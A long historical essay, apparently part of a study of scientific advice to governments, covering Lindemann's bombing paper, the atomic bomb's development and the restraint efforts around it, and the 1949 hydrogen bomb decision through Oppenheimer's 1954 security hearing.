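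Blackett called the offensive "an expensive failure" in 1961. By his count, about 500,000 Germans and 160,000 American and British airmen had died in it, while German war production kept rising. The American survey judged that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the official history by Webster and Frankland (1961), likewise judged that Bomber Command, after a poor start, eventually became decisive together with the American air forces. But those verdicts cover a much larger campaign that lasted until 1945, whereas Lindemann had forecast what Britain could do with the bombers it built by mid-1943. Germany fought on for almost two years after that.

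### Snow's warning and the replies

In his 1961 book, Snow warned against giving isolated power to a scientist with bad judgement among non-scientists. In a *Postscript* the next year, he dropped the condition about judgement. He wrote that a lone scientific adviser was dangerous "whoever he is", because ministers who could not follow a calculation had no way to choose between those who made it and those who disputed it. Jardine is inclined to agree with Snow about the bombing.

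Others thought that Snow had been unfair to Lindemann. Snow openly admired Tizard and relied heavily on Tizard's private papers. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found his excitement about power "even novelettish", citing a remark about Tizard. Snow also summarised Lindemann's housing paper inaccurately. He described a plan to destroy half of the houses in every town of more than 50,000 people, whereas Lindemann had written about towns of more than 100,000 and had counted people rather than houses. The Butt Report also counts against treating Lindemann as a crank, because it embarrassed the service whose bombers he favoured.

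The philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, accepted that Lindemann's judgement on high strategy was poor but blamed Churchill. Lindemann had Churchill's confidence but no constitutional power, and Churchill misjudged his advice. Toulmin could not see how any rule would stop a leader from confiding in one scientist, and thought that a leader sometimes ought to consult a trusted individual rather than a committee. The historian Geoffrey Barraclough, writing in The Spectator, doubted Snow's remedy of putting more scientists into government, since many non-scientists had also recognised the flaws in the case for bombing. He agreed with Snow that the opponents of bombing lost partly because they had no equally simple plan.

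Toulmin's diagnosis is better than the one offered by Crawford and Sobel's model of strategic advice, which assumes that the adviser knows the truth and may want to shade it. That model would not have alerted Churchill to the danger, because Lindemann wanted what Churchill wanted but was wrong. A leader can discover such an error only by having someone else check the work. The Cabinet did not hear from Lindemann alone, but it asked a lawyer, the High Court judge John Singleton, to weigh the competing views in a dispute about bomb tonnages. In May 1942 he reported that he doubted Germany could withstand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held it on land.

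### The five questions

Before 1935 ministers had no air defence plan that they trusted, so the decision was still open when Tizard's committee gave its advice. Radar was new to almost everyone who had to fund it. Tizard had no regular access to the prime minister and did not need it to get radar adopted, although in 1940 he did help persuade Churchill to share the cavity magnetron, the device behind short-wave radar, with the Americans. The main opponent on record was Lindemann, whose patron, Churchill, was out of office, so his opposition was easier to overcome than it would have been five years later. The decision lasted, and there is strong evidence that the committee's advice changed policy, though Wilkins and Watson-Watt might have found another sponsor.

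Lindemann's case is harder, mostly because Churchill already intended to bomb Germany. He had treated it as a priority when he was minister of munitions in 1917, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Webster and Frankland date "the coming of area bombing" to between March and November 1941. By then the RAF had found its losses in daylight raids too heavy, and night attacks on whole cities had "almost automatically" become a policy of necessity, in the words of The New York Review of Books. Lindemann's paper cannot have started the policy, because the directive authorising area bombing went out on 14 February 1942, six weeks before the paper, and bombers had burned the centre of Lübeck two nights before it. On the day of the paper itself, Churchill (1942) wrote to Lord Trenchard, a former head of the RAF, in favour of an unrestricted bombing offensive.

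Lindemann may still have had considerable influence, since the housing paper was one of hundreds he sent Churchill. A minute on bombing strategy and heavy bombers from 10 April 1941 is numbered 272, and two from 14 July are numbered 348 and 349. If he numbered them in sequence, he was writing to the prime minister nearly six times a week. Historians who look only at the housing paper may therefore miss influence he had a year earlier.

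The paper contained little new. The RAF's planners had made a similar calculation six months earlier, and it had not convinced Churchill. Lindemann added the claim about morale and the authority of a scientist from outside the RAF. Tizard and Blackett opposed him, and Hill, by then a member of Parliament, told the Commons that most British bombs "hit nothing of importance". But Portal and the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, were delighted with the paper, even though they doubted the RAF could meet its targets. Lindemann was helping a powerful ministry get what it already wanted at a time when its critics were gaining ground. The Cabinet continued the offensive, which lasted until April 1945. His paper probably did more to protect the bombers' share of the war effort than to decide what they would bomb.

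## Scientists and the decision to build and use the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

While Tizard and Lindemann were quarrelling over air defence, other scientists were trying to interest the British and American governments in an atomic bomb. They eventually succeeded, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945. In the last year of the war, some of the scientists urged their governments not to use the bomb without warning and not to hide it from the Soviet Union, but failed to persuade them. This suggests that advisers can speed up a weapon's development more easily than they can restrain what governments do with it.

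### Szilard's secrecy campaign

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases more neutrons that strike other atoms. He realised it might make a bomb possible. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

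The danger became more immediate in December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, thought Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie were the physicists most likely to see that a chain reaction might be possible, and he asked them to keep quiet about it. Joliot-Curie refused. On 22 April 1939 his Paris team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

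Szilard had more success keeping two other results out of print. In 1940 he persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on the material now called plutonium. Fermi also agreed not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. The Germans measured graphite badly and came to depend on heavy water, and their supply of it was vulnerable. But Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently missed them, so they might have missed Fermi's too.

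Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI risk organisation. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that it probably slowed German work, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. The patent did not keep the idea secret or alert the military. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, also reads Grace as finding limited or ambiguous success.

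The campaign depended on every leading laboratory agreeing, so one refusal ended most of it. Szilard was trying to slow Germany, not his own side, and by the summer of 1939 he wanted the American government to hurry.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard and Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist, visited Albert Einstein, who dictated a letter in German to Wigner. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, then suggested addressing such a letter to the president. Several drafts followed, including one by Szilard, according to Not Even Past's *The "Einstein Letter"*. Einstein signed a version dated 2 August 1939.

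Sachs feared that Roosevelt would overlook or misunderstand the letter, so he waited until he could deliver it in person on 11 October (Library of Congress, 2020). He told the president that very powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany appeared to be supporting the research. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about money. He was persuaded over breakfast the next day, according to *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, an account from the US Department of Energy's OSTI.

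Szilard had no direct access to the president, but Sachs did, and Einstein's name gave the message authority. Together they persuaded Roosevelt to form a committee. Roosevelt (1939) wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* that its members were the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy. By November the committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments.

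The committee achieved little under Lyman Briggs, the head of the bureau. Ord calls it badly run and short of resources. He notes that the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three. Einstein had to write again to speed up the work.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History nonetheless calls the letter "vital", because Roosevelt quickly set up the committee and the government reorganised the work in 1941. But British research arrived between those two events, and Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. Sachs added to the letter's reputation by describing his own part in it to a Senate committee. A JTA headline, *Einstein Revealed as Prime Mover in Development of Atomic Bomb*, gave Einstein more credit than the record of Roosevelt's committee supports.

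### The estimates that changed the pace

Until 1940 a uranium bomb looked too large to be practical. Its size depends on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back in.

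Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham, found a way to make the bomb much smaller. Their argument had three parts:

1. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits more readily. They considered a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235.
2. Other physicists had mostly thought about slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more easily. But a slow reaction would heat the uranium and blow it apart before much of it had split. Frisch and Peierls considered the fast neutrons that fission releases.
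3. If each split atom causes two more to split, about 81 doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. With fast neutrons, each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the reaction can finish before the metal has moved far.

Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated a critical mass of only "a pound or two". In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the government that an atomic bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city.

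Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low, although *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis fundamentally sound. A large error was easy to make because nobody had yet measured how readily uranium-235 reacts with fast neutrons. The critical radius is roughly inversely proportional to that reactivity, and mass depends on the cube of the radius, so assuming a reactivity three times too high would make the estimated critical mass about 27 times too low.

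Mark Oliphant, a physicist at Birmingham, passed the memorandum to Tizard, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). As with radar, the idea then went to a specialist committee, code-named MAUD. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, that existing aircraft could carry it and that it could be ready in about two years. Comparison with Ord's figures for the American programme shows that most of the committee's figures were too optimistic.

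| | MAUD estimate | American outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | about 50 kg |
| Explosive force (TNT) | 3,600 tons | about 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |
| Time from report to use | about 2 years | 4 years |

The committee underestimated the force of the explosion, but its errors about cost and time made the project look easier than it was. Nobody can know whether a government at war would have started a project that it expected to cost over 40 times the committee's estimate.

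In Washington, Briggs could delay the report's advice but not block it. He filed away his copy without showing it to his scientists. When Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, he discovered this and took the British results directly to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed Roosevelt's wartime research effort, had already received a draft in July through an office in London, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

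Bush told Roosevelt about the British findings on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt approved a larger effort. Roosevelt had known since 1939 that a bomb was conceivable, but the findings added an estimate of how much material it needed and when it could be ready. Ord counts Bush among those who had previously blocked a faster effort. If Calvert and Myers are right about biased advisers, support from a former sceptic should have carried particular weight.

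He acted before American scientists had finished checking those estimates. Bush had asked a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to examine critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British work. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, earlier that year, Compton had thought a military use within two years unlikely but warned against letting an enemy achieve one first. On 6 November, four weeks after Bush's meeting, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that fission bombs might dominate warfare within a few years.

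Bush also told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want American scientists to do the same, and gave nuclear policy to a small, high-level committee. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence Lawrence and Compton. Ord considers the exclusion a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean. Some of them later wanted to argue for restraint, but because of the exclusion they had no regular way to reach the president.

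### Racing a rival that had slowed down

Most of the scientists who pressed for a bomb were afraid that Germany would build one first. Frisch and Peierls had argued that no shelter would protect Britain from a German bomb, so the best defence was to be able to threaten retaliation. On 22 June 1942 Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, he would expect them to be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog, Restricted Data, that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He thinks Compton's fear was genuine but also served his aim of speeding up the American programme.

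That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists working on the project thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war. They also needed the labour and raw materials elsewhere.

Haydn Belfield argues that the American and British scientists were urging a race against Germany when Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project was not needed to deter a German bomb, and its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* adds that without the American project, Soviet spies would have had no secrets to steal that could speed up the Soviet one. Belfield sees the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s as another mistaken race.

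One objection is that nobody in Washington knew about the German decision. German scientists had discovered fission, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Ord thinks racing was reasonable on that evidence, though he adds that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act in 1942, but replies that their mistake shows why a state should keep checking whether its rival is racing. He also considers it significant that the project continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not racing.

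The timing of the intelligence supports this last point. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not accept this conclusion as final while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientist leading an Allied search for German nuclear work in Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves apparently remained unconvinced until spring 1945.

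Groves's standard of proof made further checking almost useless, because intelligence officers can rarely prove that a secret project does not exist. Regular checks on a rival can slow a programme only if the programme's leaders have decided what evidence would persuade them to slow down. By 1944 the programme had a purpose besides deterring Germany. In June 1943 Bush had talked to Roosevelt about using the bomb against Japan and said that this would change the emphasis of the work.

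Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in late 1944, when it was clear that there was no race with Germany. He later wrote that "the whole purpose" of his being there had ceased. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) adds that Rotblat had heard Groves say at dinner that the project's new purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, and his departure did not change the programme. Wellerstein notes that other factors may have contributed to his decision.

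Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. The 1939 committee achieved so little that the American bomb might have been ready at the same time even if he had not written his letter. Belfield's criticism fits Compton's 1942 memos better than Einstein's letter.

### Attempts at restraint

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, learned how far the project had got when he visited Los Alamos after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He foresaw a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and thought that only a universal agreement could prevent it. Under such an agreement, countries would exchange information and let others see their industries and military preparations. He thought scientists who knew each other across borders could make the first contacts.

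Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and wrote a memo for the president. Ord thinks Bohr convinced Roosevelt, while von Hippel reports only that Roosevelt expressed interest in talking to Stalin about the bomb. Churchill rejected the idea, and Roosevelt did not pursue it. Churchill was especially angry about the proposed contacts between scientists and told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

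Bohr had access to both Roosevelt and Churchill, but Churchill firmly opposed his proposal to tell the Soviets about the bomb. Ord argues that there was little to lose by telling them, because their spies were already supplying them with secrets. But Roosevelt and Churchill did not know the extent of the spying, and Ord is unsure whether the plan was wise given what they knew. Bohr's ideas reappeared in post-war plans for international control.

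In May 1945 Compton allowed James Franck to organise a study of the bomb's social and political implications at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had designed the reactors that made plutonium. Franck was a refugee who had worked on Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War. Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg were among his co-authors. Their report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations and consult them about its use.

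Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. It went to the Interim Committee, a group chaired by Stimson that advised on the bomb's use. In June the committee asked a scientific panel whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. The panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They considered many options but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

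Von Hippel objects that the committee's question left out what the Soviet Union would learn from a surprise attack, which was the Franck Report's main concern. In Jost and colleagues' terms, the committee's problem representation was how to end the war with Japan, so the panel could answer honestly without addressing the danger of an arms race. Unlike the supporters of MAUD, the Chicago scientists also had to contend with four eminent physicists who had looked at their main proposal and declined to support it.

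In March 1945 Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein to send to Roosevelt, who died in April without reading it. Harry Truman's White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who advised the new president on atomic matters and soon became secretary of state. Szilard took the chemist Harold Urey with him. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that the government had spent $2 billion on the bomb and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Byrnes also saw the bomb as a way to intimidate Stalin, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*.

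On 17 July, Szilard and 69 others from the project signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused to surrender, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that Szilard had softened an earlier draft, which opposed any use of the bomb. Truman never saw the petition. Ord says Byrnes stopped it but gives no source. Groves responded by taking action against Szilard and firing many of the signatories.

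### Whether acceleration was easier

Scientists who wanted a faster programme made their case before Roosevelt had committed himself. He had no nuclear policy in 1939 and only a small research effort in 1941. Bohr and the Chicago scientists sought restraint later, when the programme was enormous and its leaders increasingly expected to use the bomb. Timing therefore explains some of why advice to accelerate was more successful than advice to hold back. Szilard's secrecy campaign, an early attempt at restraint, had some success.

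Acceleration was not easy either. Sachs got a hearing, but two years passed before the programme grew. Still, the supporters of acceleration faced delay and indifference, and nobody with Churchill's power was determined to stop them. They also needed to persuade only one government at a time, whereas Szilard's campaign needed Joliot-Curie's consent, and Bohr's plan needed two Allied leaders to agree before anyone could approach Stalin. Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb outlasted the German threat that had justified it.

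Germany is the best counterexample. In April 1942, about three months before the Americans, German physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it consumed. Ord reports that Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist on the project, later recognised that this result could have supported a large expansion. The physicists did not ask for one, and their estimate of three or four years helped persuade the government to put its resources elsewhere.

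The British scientists who promised a bomb in about two years were too optimistic, but their advice helped start a crash programme. The German physicists' estimate was closer to the time the Americans took, and it helped prevent a crash programme in Germany. Whatever the German physicists' motives, their advice slowed a weapon more than Bohr's or Franck's did. Their technical judgement that the bomb would come too late gave their government a military reason to wait. Bohr and Franck accepted that the bomb would work and based their arguments on its political consequences, on which leaders had less reason to defer to physicists.

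## The hydrogen bomb decision and the fall of Oppenheimer, 1945 to 1954

Bohr and Franck could only urge leaders to seek an agreement on atomic weapons, but in 1946 the American government asked Robert Oppenheimer to help design such an agreement. He later chaired the government's main committee of nuclear advisers, which in 1949 recommended against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that draws much of its power from fusing heavy hydrogen. President Harry Truman ordered the programme anyway. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, which ended his career as an adviser.

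### The plan for international control

In January 1946 James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. They asked a board of consultants for a plan. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the others involved knew little or nothing about how atomic energy worked, so Oppenheimer taught them and then drafted most of the report.

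The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from making bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity. Countries could still operate power reactors, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in another form of the element to make it unsuitable for explosives. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead if the agreement collapsed.

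Denaturing was the weakest part of the design. The report admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and Groves and some scientists criticised the plan for depending on it. The plan also did not settle what would happen to the existing American bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the report that the whole plan depended on Soviet cooperation.

Truman gave the job of presenting the American proposal to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" and made several changes:

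- No country could use its United Nations veto to block action on atomic matters.
- Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything important.
- Private companies, not the authority, would mine and refine uranium.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, telling delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months. The Soviets wanted to keep the veto and leave each country to punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

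Baruch made the plan easier for Stalin to refuse. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The argument over the veto was unnecessary, since other countries could go to war against a violator whatever the UN decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed anyway. By mid-1946 Truman had lost interest, and both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Oppenheimer's technical knowledge helped him write a proposal, but it gave him no influence over who presented it or whether Stalin accepted it.

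Secrecy also distorted American thinking. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that he would not reveal this effort, so others could not question the assumption behind his forecast, and that secrecy rules stopped those who disagreed from making their case. Truman believed Groves, so he had little reason to bargain away a monopoly he expected to last.

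Even military planners did not know how many bombs they had. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most of the proposed American responses were extensions of existing work, such as producing more uranium and more bombs. The director of Los Alamos suggested a six-day working week. Edward Teller instead wanted the fastest possible programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Scientists had studied the idea for seven years without giving it high priority.

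The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that Lilienthal now chaired, asked its General Advisory Committee what to do. The question was much broader than the one Stimson's scientific panel had considered in 1945, and included whether the country would use a Super if it had one and what the weapon would be worth compared with ordinary atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Soviet specialist George Kennan, among others.

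The General Advisory Committee (1949) called for more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield and work on "boosters", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. But all eight members opposed an all-out effort to build the Super.

The committee expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. These figures fit the rule that the area a blast destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its energy, since 1,000^(2/3) is 100. The committee could not say whether the Super would cost less than existing bombs for the same amount of damage. Its main use would be against large cities.

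Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex saying the United States should renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage, and that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". They also hoped an American refusal would set an example. If the Soviet Union built a Super anyway, they argued, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs. That argument depended on building many more atomic bombs. The stockpile had only recently passed 100, enough to destroy about as much ground as one Super at the top of the committee's range.

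Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, wrote a separate annex in harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they were more open to an international agreement. They wanted Truman to declare the Super wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors because existing instruments would probably detect a test.

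Fermi and Rabi's proposal was the better one to put to a president because it offered a way to find out whether the Soviet Union would agree to limits, and a fairly easy way to notice if it cheated. The majority asked him to give up a weapon and get nothing definite in return. Nobody tried Fermi and Rabi's approach. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. He thought they might have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

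### How the Super's supporters won

The Commission ordinarily consulted the Department of Defense and then decided whether to develop a new weapon. This time the commissioners reported that they could not settle the question themselves, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. That hurt Oppenheimer's committee, which had Lilienthal's sympathy but no direct channel to the president. Truman had met Oppenheimer in October 1945 and afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist".

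The Super's supporters had better connections. Teller's allies at Berkeley were Ernest Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez. They worked with Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, and Robert LeBaron at the Department of Defense. In Congress they had the support of Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and his chief of staff, William Borden. According to York, the group worked together to win over the whole government as quickly as possible.

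Truman asked each commissioner for a written opinion, which allowed Strauss to put his case directly to the president. Time's *The Atom* reported that two commissioners favoured an all-out effort, two opposed it and one was undecided, though York counts a majority on Lilienthal's side. Truman then handed the question to Lilienthal, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was now secretary of state. Of the three, only Lilienthal shared the advisory committee's view.

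Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met on 31 January 1950, a few days after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. According to Time, they discussed whether Fuchs had given the Russians a head start on the hydrogen bomb. Acheson and Johnson voted to go ahead, Lilienthal voted against, and Truman announced the programme that afternoon. Time was reporting on a charge that opponents had delayed the bomb, so its account may make the hesitation look worse than it was.

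Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had told the government that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that the United States would at best become a second-class power if it held back. Most Americans already thought their country had to respond to the Soviet atomic test, and the Communists had just taken power in China. Truman's only reason to hold back was the hope that restraint would set an example.

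Truman showed little sign of wanting to hold back before he heard from Strauss and the others, so they probably did not have to persuade him to compete with the Soviet Union. But they did shift the competition to the hydrogen bomb. Without them, Truman might have received and approved a list of improvements to fission bombs instead.

### The design that did not work

Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to build. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) still could not establish whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. The main physical question was whether a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would keep burning along its length after a fission bomb ignited one end.

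Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design in 1951, while Los Alamos was finishing calculations for a test called George. Their design let a small fission explosion set off a fusion explosion of any size. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952 with a device called Mike, which released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

The report does not support critics' later accusation that Oppenheimer exaggerated the technical difficulties because he had moral objections. It said that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and Mike exploded three years later.

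Even so, the committee had made its advice vulnerable to technical progress. It wrote that its reasons stemmed "in large part from the technical nature of the super", and that part of its case no longer held once someone found a better design. The moral objections still applied to the new design, but they had no more technical authority than Bohr's and Franck's warnings had.

Scientists who understood the physics equally well disagreed about whether to look for a better design. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, quotes Teller saying in old age that he was "afraid of ignorance". Hans Bethe said he would have been happy to remain ignorant. Eugene Wigner thought somebody would have invented the hydrogen bomb by 1960 even if Teller had never been born. If Wigner was right, Teller influenced the pace of the arms race more than its outcome.

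### What waiting would have cost

York, who also wrote a 1976 book on the dispute, *The Advisors*, tried to work out how far the United States could have fallen behind if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and yielded the equivalent of a few hundred thousand tons of TNT. York assumed that this test would have provoked an American crash programme that took no longer than the real one did.

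| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have been about five months behind the Soviet Union. York thought the gap would hardly matter because turning a test device into a large stock of weapons takes years and the United States had more production capacity. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which it tested in the same month as Mike. York put the 1955 Soviet explosion at about a fifth of the yield of Bravo, the largest American test of 1954. Bravo yielded 15 megatons, so the Soviet explosion would have been about 3 megatons. By the two-thirds rule, three or four of the 500-kiloton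 bombs would have destroyed as much ground as the Soviet bomb.

Soviet history makes it less likely that an American refusal to build the hydrogen bomb would have prevented the weapon. Both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, after several years of serious study. The Soviet device of August 1953 was also the first to use lithium deuteride, a more practical fuel than the liquid deuterium in the American Mike device. Soviet scientists were evidently doing more than copying American work.

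This makes York's most probable case less certain. He expected the Soviets to take much longer without Mike, because the test had shown that a much larger explosion was possible and its fallout may have contained clues to the design. But he was working from tests and public Soviet statements, and could not show that the Soviets had used any such clues. His worst case is less affected, because the real Soviet programme had whatever help Mike gave it and there is no obvious reason it would have gone faster without Mike.

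York's estimate covers the military risk better than the political one. Americans had panicked over the Soviet atomic test of 1949 even though most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. A president who had publicly renounced the Super would have been in serious trouble if the Soviets had then built one first, even by five months. York thought the chance that waiting would have led to an agreement was much less than even, but that the small military risk was worth taking because the benefit would have been so great.

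### The proposal for a test standstill

Some advisers made one more attempt to restrain hydrogen bomb development before the first test, Mike. From April 1952 Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel on disarmament whose members included Bush. That autumn, the panel's paper "The Timing of the Thermonuclear Test" urged the government not to carry out the test, so that the United States and the Soviet Union could seek a standstill. The historian Gregg Herken reprinted excerpts in the book that contains his chapter *A Vested Interest in This Field*.

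Fermi and Rabi had noticed in 1949 that no country could be sure it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and that other countries could probably detect the test. A standstill could have relied on this. If York is right about the fallout, waiting would also have kept useful information from the Soviet Union.

But the advisers were now asking Truman to stop a programme he had started nearly three years earlier, and a device was almost ready. In July Teller's supporters had secured a second weapons laboratory for him, at Livermore in California. The test went ahead three days before the election of Truman's successor.

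### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer remained a government adviser for a time under Eisenhower. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) recounts his appearance before a security panel of the Atomic Energy Commission in the winter and spring of 1954. The Commission's chairman by then was Strauss, his opponent in an earlier dispute in which the advisory committee had sided with Oppenheimer but the White House had sided with Strauss.

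The hearing revisited the advice of 1949. Oppenheimer had to explain the wording of the two annexes, and said that the majority's was "not quite" as ethical and fundamental as Fermi and Rabi's. He lost his clearance at the end of the proceedings. Von Hippel links the end of Oppenheimer's advisory career to his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although it came more than four years after that opposition. In the meantime he had continued to promote a larger arsenal of battlefield nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to argue that he opposed arming the country.

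Some of the hostility toward Oppenheimer came from the belief that he and his allies had delayed the American hydrogen bomb. According to Time, two Washington reporters concluded that opposition had caused part of an unnecessary delay. The committee's report came only three months before Truman's decision, so its advice cannot have delayed the order by more than that. Its members might still have discouraged other scientists from joining the programme, which would be much harder to measure.

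The hearing showed scientists that unwelcome advice could be held against them years later, after a change of president. No one knows how many kept quiet as a result, and some already had reason to be careful. Von Hippel notes that after Fuchs's confession in 1950, nuclear scientists who wanted agreements with the Soviet Union came under heavy surveillance. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans had founded to campaign on nuclear policy, declined.

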